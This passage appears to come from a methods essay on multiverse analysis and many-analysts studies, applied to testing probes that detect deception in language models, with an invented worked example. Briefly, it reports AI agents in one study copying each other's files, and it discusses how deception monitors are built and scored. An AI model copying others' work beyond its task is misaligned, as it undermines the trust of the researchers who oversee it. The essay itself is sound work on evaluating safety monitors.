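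Gao and Xiao gave their agents written AI reviews and let them revise. Although 42% of the agents changed a measure, the spread barely changed. The agents then saw the five highest-rated reports, and the spread fell by 80% to 99% among agents that converged on the same kind of measure. Much of this fall came from imitation. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars.

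A reviewer who sees only the final analysis can't tell how many others the analyst tried. Miao and colleagues therefore propose the m-value, which measures how unusual a reported result is among analyses that passed review. If $T$ is the result of a random analysis from that set and $t_0$ is the reported result, then

$$m=2\min\{P(T\le t_0),\;P(T\ge t_0)\}.$$

They estimated the m-value for the human immigration results using 4,392 agent analyses, at a cost of about $100. Of the human results, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if they were typical of the agent analyses.

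Miao and colleagues see this as a sign of selective reporting. It could also reflect gaps in the agents' coverage, since about a fifth of the human analyses used methods that no agent had tried. An m-value for a monitor would be even harder to interpret. If only 10 of 1,000 agent-built probes scored as high as a published probe, its m-value would be 0.02, but the published probe might simply be better. A test on new data would be needed to tell whether it was better or had scored high by chance.

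### A study design for a deception monitor

A search of arXiv found no many-analysts study of a deception monitor, though one may exist elsewhere. Many-analysts studies of other subjects suggest how to run one.

The organisers would start with a question precise enough that different answers are real disagreements, such as whether a probe catches at least five percentage points more deceptive responses than a text classifier when both have a 1% false-positive rate. They would also fix the definition of deception and the model to monitor. Each team would build both the probe and the classifier, which would show how much the answer depends on the effort put into the baseline classifier.

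All teams would receive the same transcripts, labels and saved activations, so differences in rounding or in the model's replies could not affect the comparison. Saving the activations from every layer is feasible. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers with 3,584 activations each, which take up about 0.3 megabytes per token at 16 bits per number. Ten thousand replies of 200 tokens would need about 600 gigabytes.

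If the organisers shared only saved activations, teams could not vary the wording of the training prompt, which was the choice that mattered most in Natarajan and colleagues' sweep. Teams should therefore be able to write their own training prompts and have the organisers run them through the same model.

The organisers would withhold the test set, which would include kinds of deception missing from the training data. Each team would submit its finished code and thresholds, and the organisers would score them once. Before anyone saw the scores, the teams would review each other's methods, as the analysts in the soccer study did without seeing each other's results. If they found a mistake like the one with clubs and leagues, they could correct it without knowing whose conclusion the correction would support. The organisers would publish the results with and without such corrections.

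To separate the teams' choices from luck in training, the organisers could retrain each submission with $r$ seeds. Let $V$ be the variance of the teams' average scores and $W$ the average variance between seeds within a team. The variance due to the teams' choices is then approximately

$$V-\frac{W}{r}.$$

If the team averages have a standard deviation of 0.06 and scores across seeds within a team have a standard deviation of 0.04, then with five seeds per team, the estimated standard deviation due to the teams' choices is 0.057. With 20 teams and roughly normal scores, the standard error of that estimate would be about 18% of its value.

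Working out which choices caused the spread would be harder. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) reports that the decisions Breznau and colleagues identified in the original immigration study left about 95% of the variance unexplained. Its software groups decisions directly from the analysts' code instead of using a fixed list, so it can pick up choices that a team left out of its report.

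The organisers should also keep each monitor's score for every test response, because methods that look different can produce nearly the same monitor. Natarajan and colleagues found that probes trained on prompts about evasion, exaggeration, forgery and white lies gave scores that correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.97. Twenty teams using different prompts might therefore build only a few distinct monitors.

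AI agents could carry out the same task as a separate group. They should run on models from several developers, with a neutral prompt and a rule for what counts as "yes". Each would need an isolated workspace, since Gao and Xiao's agents copied each other's files in trial runs without one. Agents in that study cost about $10 each. At that rate, a hundred would add about $1,000, plus the cost of training the monitors. Comparing the agents' choices with the human teams' would show which options the agents had missed.

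## How to report robustness to arbitrary choices

A team that can't recruit twenty others can still test whether its result holds under other choices it could have made. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide to multiverse analysis for researchers in any field, divides the work into five stages. The first two are deciding what to test and defining the grid of specifications. The team should finish both before it sees any test scores.

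### Fixing the grid before the test

Suppose a team has built a deception probe from a small neural network and wants to know whether it beats a linear probe fitted by logistic regression. This example and its numbers are invented.

The team writes down the exact quantity it will estimate, because "the neural probe is better" is too vague to test. The quantity is the difference in AUROC, neural minus linear, when both probes are trained on instruction pairs and tested on 400 responses from one language model, half of them deceptive. Every specification has to estimate this same quantity, a condition that *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) states formally. The grid therefore doesn't vary the metric or the rule for labelling deception. To try a second labelling rule, the team should run a second grid.

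Next, the team lists its choices and gives a reason for the options.

| Choice | Options | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | A quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the model | No theory favours one of them |
| Pooling | Mean, maximum, last token, weighted mean | Earlier work on deception probes compared these four |
| Training prompt | Five pairs of honest and deceptive instructions | Three tell the model to deceive and two tell it to play a liar, and both approaches are common |
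| Seed | Five | Nobody has a reason to prefer one |

This gives 3 × 4 × 5 × 5 = 300 specifications for each probe. The seed determines which training examples the probes get and the neural probe's starting weights.

Short and colleagues call an option defensible if a paper that used only that option could get through peer review. They apply the same test to whole combinations, because options that are reasonable separately can be unreasonable together. For example, some teams drop the last five tokens of a response, and others read only the last token. A team that did both would read only the sixth token from the end, with no particular reason for choosing it.

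Software defaults belong on the list too. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) reanalysed three social science studies in *Making Uncertainty Visible* and found that each involved decisions the original researchers had not made explicitly, such as a default rule for when an algorithm should stop. For a probe, such decisions could include the number of training steps, which may have put the linear baseline at a disadvantage in the Gemini study.

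Both probes should get the same tuning budget. Here each gets the same 60 combinations of layer, pooling and prompt, with the same five seeds. If the team also tries four widths for the neural network, it should try four regularisation strengths for the linear probe. Otherwise the neural probe could score higher by chance, just because the team tried more versions of it.

The plan also needs a rule for failed runs, for example that the team will retry each one once and report it as failed if it fails again. In one of the reanalyses by Linde and colleagues, some language models gave no usable label for many of the sentences they were asked to classify. These failures were more common for some political parties than for others, and the study compared parties, so leaving them out could have biased the result. A report should therefore give the number of failed runs under each option as well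 as the total.

Teams may also drop specifications that fall below a quality threshold set in advance, such as a minimum validation AUROC for both probes. Short and colleagues warn against choosing which specifications to drop by effect size, since a larger effect can come from bias. The team in the example should not drop a layer because the neural probe's lead is small there.

### What the 300 comparisons show

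The team runs everything and subtracts the linear probe's test AUROC from the neural probe's in each of the 300 specifications.

| Training prompt | Median difference | Specifications favouring the neural probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.055 | 60 of 60 |
| 2 | +0.035 | 58 of 60 |
| 3 | +0.015 | 45 of 60 |
| 4 (plays a liar) | +0.005 | 35 of 60 |
| 5 (plays a liar) | −0.035 | 3 of 60 |
| All | +0.015 | 201 of 300 |

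The neural probe does better in 67% of specifications and the linear probe in the other 33%, and the difference between their scores ranges from −0.075 to +0.105. The prompt accounts for 69% of the variance in this difference, the seed for 15%, pooling for 11% and the layer for 5%. A choice that changed both probes' scores equally would account for none of it, however much it changed the scores.

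A team that had used only prompt 1 could truthfully have reported that its probe won in all 60 specifications, across every layer, pooling rule and seed. Breaking the results down by prompt reveals the problem. *IPMAN* (2026) argues that the usual multiverse plots make it hard to see which specifications produced which results. A short table that breaks down the results by the most important choice can help.

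Each of the 300 comparisons uses the same settings for both probes, but a user would tune each probe separately. So the team also averages the validation AUROC of each combination of settings over the five seeds and picks the best combination for each probe. The neural probe does best with prompt 2 and the linear probe with prompt 5. With these settings, their test AUROCs average 0.874 and 0.862, a difference of 0.012. The neural probe's largest leads came with a prompt that works poorly for the linear probe, so they are weak evidence of how two well-tuned probes compare.

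Finally, the team compares the verdicts of the two selected probes, using one seed of each. The verdicts differ on 48 of the 400 responses (88% agreement, kappa 0.76). Verdicts from two seeds of the neural probe differ on 28, so switching to the other kind of probe changes 20 more verdicts than retraining the neural probe with a different seed.

### Why 300 results are not 300 pieces of evidence

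An ordinary significance test on the 300 differences would overstate the evidence, because it treats them as independent observations. The differences have a mean of 0.015 and a standard deviation of 0.037. Dividing the standard deviation by √300 gives a standard error of 0.002, which puts the mean about seven standard errors above zero. Using ten seeds instead of five would raise that to about ten standard errors without adding any test responses or prompts.

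The calculation is wrong because it treats the specifications as independent. All 300 use the same 400 responses, and each prompt appears in 60 of them. If $N$ results have the same variance and every pair has a correlation of $\rho$, their average is only as precise as the average of

$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent results. With $N=300$ and $\rho=0.5$, that is about two. Short and colleagues call this problem pseudoreplication.

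The choice of prompt matters most here, and the team tried only five. If the team treats the five prompt averages as its sample, the standard error is 0.015, and the mean is only one standard error above zero. Even this understates the uncertainty, because the team picked the prompts by hand rather than at random from all reasonable prompts. The standard error also leaves out the error that comes from sharing one set of test responses.

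A version of the shuffling test from the hurricane study accounts for the specifications sharing the same test responses. The team converts each probe's scores to ranks, picks a random set of responses, and swaps the two probes' ranks on them. It makes the same swaps in all 300 specifications, recomputes the median difference, and repeats the whole process thousands of times. If the real median is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, luck in the test responses is an unlikely explanation. The test doesn't show whether the difference holds for prompts outside the grid.

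Economists have a related problem. They often list robustness checks without measuring how much robustness the checks show together. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (Prallon, 2026) proposes a "robustness radius" to measure how far the quantities estimated in the checks are from the one estimated in the main result.

### Adding retraining to test-set error

The difference of 0.012 between the tuned probes needs a margin of error that covers variation from both the choice of test responses and the training run. Common methods cover only one of these. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) resamples the test cases and notes that this leaves out variation from model fitting. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) trains both methods with the same seeds and resamples the differences between them, but keeps the test set fixed.

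*When Stillness Looks Fake* (2026), a study of deepfake detectors, adds the two sources together. For methods $A$ and $B$ with $k$ seeds each, the standard error of their difference is

$$SE=\sqrt{V_{\text{test}}+\frac{s_A^2}{k}+\frac{s_B^2}{k}}.$$

Here $V_{\text{test}}$ is the variance of the difference across resamples of the test cases, with the same resample used for both methods, and $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the methods' standard deviations across seeds. The researcher should resample related cases, such as several videos of one person, as a group.

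Suppose resampling the 400 responses gives a standard error of 0.010, and the scores vary between seeds with standard deviations of 0.013 for the neural probe and 0.009 for the linear one. With five seeds,

$$SE=\sqrt{0.000100+0.000034+0.000016}\approx 0.012.$$

The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.012 to 0.036. Training with 50 seeds would only cut the standard error to 0.0102, because the same 400 test responses would still limit it. Adding test responses would reduce the standard error more.

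*The MultiBERTs* (2021) offers an alternative called the Multi-Bootstrap, which resamples seeds and test cases together and recomputes the difference each time. With only five seeds, it slightly understates the uncertainty, because resampling five values gives, on average, 80% of the correct variance. If a method was run with just one seed, resampling can't estimate its seed variance. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) instead uses the seed variance from similar models that had several runs, which is reasonable if the models are in fact similar.

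Using the same seeds for both methods can shrink the error in comparing them, as using the same test splits does for OOD detectors. This works only if sharing seeds makes the two methods' scores rise and fall together. That may well happen if the seed gives two probes the same training examples, but it probably won't if the seed only sets their starting weights.

All of this assumes that the team averages over seeds. A team that plans to deploy its best seed should repeat that selection as part of its error estimate, as the Gemini study does with its best-of-100 bootstrap.

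The invented paper could then claim:

> The neural probe had a higher AUROC than the linear probe in 67% of 300 paired specifications (median difference 0.015, range −0.075 to 0.105). The result depended mainly on the training prompt. When we tuned each probe on validation data, the difference was 0.012 (95% interval −0.012 to 0.036), so we do not conclude that either probe is better.

The 67% is a share of this grid, not the probability that the neural probe is better. The claim also covers only one language model, which is a sensible limit because the same change can affect models very differently. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* reports that the same small change to the prompt in a simulated Prisoner's Dilemma shifted cooperation by 76 percentage points in one leading model and by 1 point in another.

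### What a grid costs

The team can train all 600 probes from one set of saved activations, which avoids rerunning the language model for each probe. The model processes the training texts once for each of the five prompts and the validation and test responses once, and the team saves the activations at three layers. With 400 training texts of 30 tokens per prompt and 800 responses of 200 tokens, the model processes 220,000 tokens. For a model the size of Gemma 2 9B, the saved activations would take up about 5 gigabytes.

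Testing takes much more compute when the choice concerns the monitored model itself, such as how researchers fine-tuned it to deceive, because each option needs its own fine-tuning run and a new set of activations. The team can still run the full probe grid on every version, since the probes take little compute. But 600 probes on each of three fine-tuned models still cover only three models, and the team should not report them as a larger sample.

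When a full grid requires too many runs, a team can run a balanced fraction of it. For example, five choices with two options each make 32 combinations. If the team runs only the 16 that use the second option an even number of times, each option still appears in eight runs, and each pair of options from different choices appears together in four. However, the team can't then distinguish the effect of any one choice from the joint interaction of the other four.

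That is usually safe, because interactions among four choices tend to be small. Smaller fractions are riskier. Eight runs are enough to test seven two-option choices, but they can't separate each choice's effect from interactions between pairs of the others. Such interactions can be large, as one was in the circuit study, and researchers could then attribute the effect to the wrong choice.

Random sampling is simpler and works for a grid of any size. If a fraction $p$ of a large grid favours one probe, the estimate from $n$ random specifications has a standard error of

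$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With $p=0.67$ and $n=400$, the formula gives 2.4 percentage points, whether the grid has ten thousand specifications or a billion. This measures how well the sample represents the grid, not how strong the evidence for the probe is. Random samples also tend to miss extremes. Sixty draws have a 55% chance of including none of the top 1% of specifications, so the range in a sample is usually narrower than the range across the full grid.

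In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh had language models answer political survey questions as simulated voters, and used 600 specifications to study a grid of 2,592 cells. The gap between parties had the expected direction in 95%, 95% and 83% of cases on the three questions. On gun control, question framing accounted for 16% of the variance and model choice for 6.5%. The results therefore provided evidence that the finding held up and evidence of what could weaken it.

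### Registering the plan

A grid is a safeguard only if the team can't trim it after seeing the results. Preregistration means filing a dated public plan before collecting the data, and Short and colleagues recommend it for multiverse analyses too. They want the plan to list the specifications the team rejected and why, as well as those it kept.

In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) argues for preregistering studies that use language models as experimental subjects. She measured anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen, across 2,430 combinations of model, system prompt, anchor distance, way of presenting the anchor, question and treatment of outliers. The results ranged from below 0 to above 1 on an index where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. A researcher could pick three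 models that all show human-like anchoring and present them as a robustness check.

Not all of that spread comes from arbitrary choices, because the grid includes nine models and five questions, and the models may differ in how susceptible they are. The demonstration is still good evidence of how much room researchers have to select a result.

Researchers using Vaccaro's template are asked to give exact model versions, the full text of every prompt, the rule for handling refusals and, if a language model does the scoring, its version and instructions. If they test several models or prompts, they have to name them all beforehand and report them all afterwards. The plan may branch, as long as they state the conditions in advance. For example, a team testing a monitor could plan to switch to harder test cases if both probes score above 0.98 in a pilot.

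Vaccaro argues that preregistration matters more when experiments are cheap, because nothing else discourages people from trying configurations until one works. She is responding to some economists who see little point in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. A team could still explore in private and then register the configuration that worked best, so in her template she asks how many prompts and models the team tried during development. Honest teams might not think to mention this unless asked, though dishonest ones can still lie.

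*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to make private exploration less useful. Researchers develop their method on current models, then register it along with a rule for which future models qualify. They run the final test on the first qualifying model released after registration, so they can't tune their prompts to it beforehand.

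They tried this on two tasks with known answers, using 20 models and 11 configurations. In the first, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, and the true share was presumably zero. In the second, models judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, and the second day should have been chosen half the time. A configuration counted as a successful manipulation if its result exceeded the true rate by at least 3 percentage points. Of the configurations that succeeded on one model, 73.9% failed on the next in the first task and 72.7% in the second. In their own preregistered run, six of seven failed.

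These figures need a baseline. With 100 diary pairs, coin flips would reach 53% about 31% of the time, so many of the "manipulations" could be noise that would disappear on any new model. In the published diary results, 24% of all configurations reached this threshold, compared with 27% of those that had reached it on the previous model. Choosing a configuration because it had worked before therefore gave a researcher almost no advantage. On the peer reviews, the figures were 12% and 26%, so some of the advantage carried over.

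The median wait for a new model was about ten days. It would probably be longer for probes, because all the qualifying models came from four companies that keep most of their models' activations private. In a plan for a probe, the team would also have to write "halfway through the model" instead of "layer 20", and it would have to retrain the probe. The team would then learn whether the probe's advantage extends to a new model, which is a harder test than new data from the old one.

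### Large grids and the case for tiers

Very large grids raise the most concern that poor analyses will outnumber good ones. Rohrer and colleagues cite a political science multiverse with 3.6 billion specifications. The sociologist Katrin Auspurg, a critic of that multiverse, wrote that such exercises drown "valid models in misspecified ones" (quoted by Linde and colleagues). A grid can also make a result look more robust than it is. If the team in the invented example added 20 near-copies of prompt 1, the neural probe's share of wins would rise from 67% to 93%.

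In *Reply to Auspurg*, Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) defend their use of 3.6 billion estimates. They argue that researchers disagree about which models are justified, so a critic who first narrows the set may remove the disagreement the analysis was meant to measure. They add that over 65% of the coefficients in Auspurg's narrower set were not statistically significant. This is weaker support than it sounds, because a coefficient can miss significance when the data are sparse, even if all the models agree.

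Sorting the options into tiers can accommodate both sides. The first tier contains the options that the team considers equivalent and well justified, and the second contains those it is unsure about. Options that answer a different question get their own analysis. Linde and colleagues did something similar when they separated two statistical models that estimate different quantities. They prefer small, preregistered grids and suggest that independent experts review the options before anyone runs them.

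If the team in the invented example had doubted from the start that playing a liar is the same as lying, it would have put prompts 1 to 3 in the first tier and prompts 4 and 5 in the second.

| Tier | Specifications | Favouring the neural probe | Median difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (told to deceive) | 180 | 91% | +0.035 |
| Second (told to play a liar) | 120 | 32% | −0.015 |

The same 300 results now support a more specific claim, that the neural probe usually does better when the training prompts tell the model to deceive. A team could have produced the same table by choosing this division after seeing the scores, to make its probe look better, so when the plan was written matters as much as the tiers.

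Sorting options into tiers takes judgement, because the usual scores aren't always enough. Linde and colleagues struggled to decide whether different text classifiers were equivalent. One had the best F1 score in the original study, which was a reason to use it alone, but they included the others because F1 doesn't show whether a classifier makes more errors for some political parties than for others. They concede that a critic could reasonably disagree, and they published their reasons so that critics can challenge the decision.
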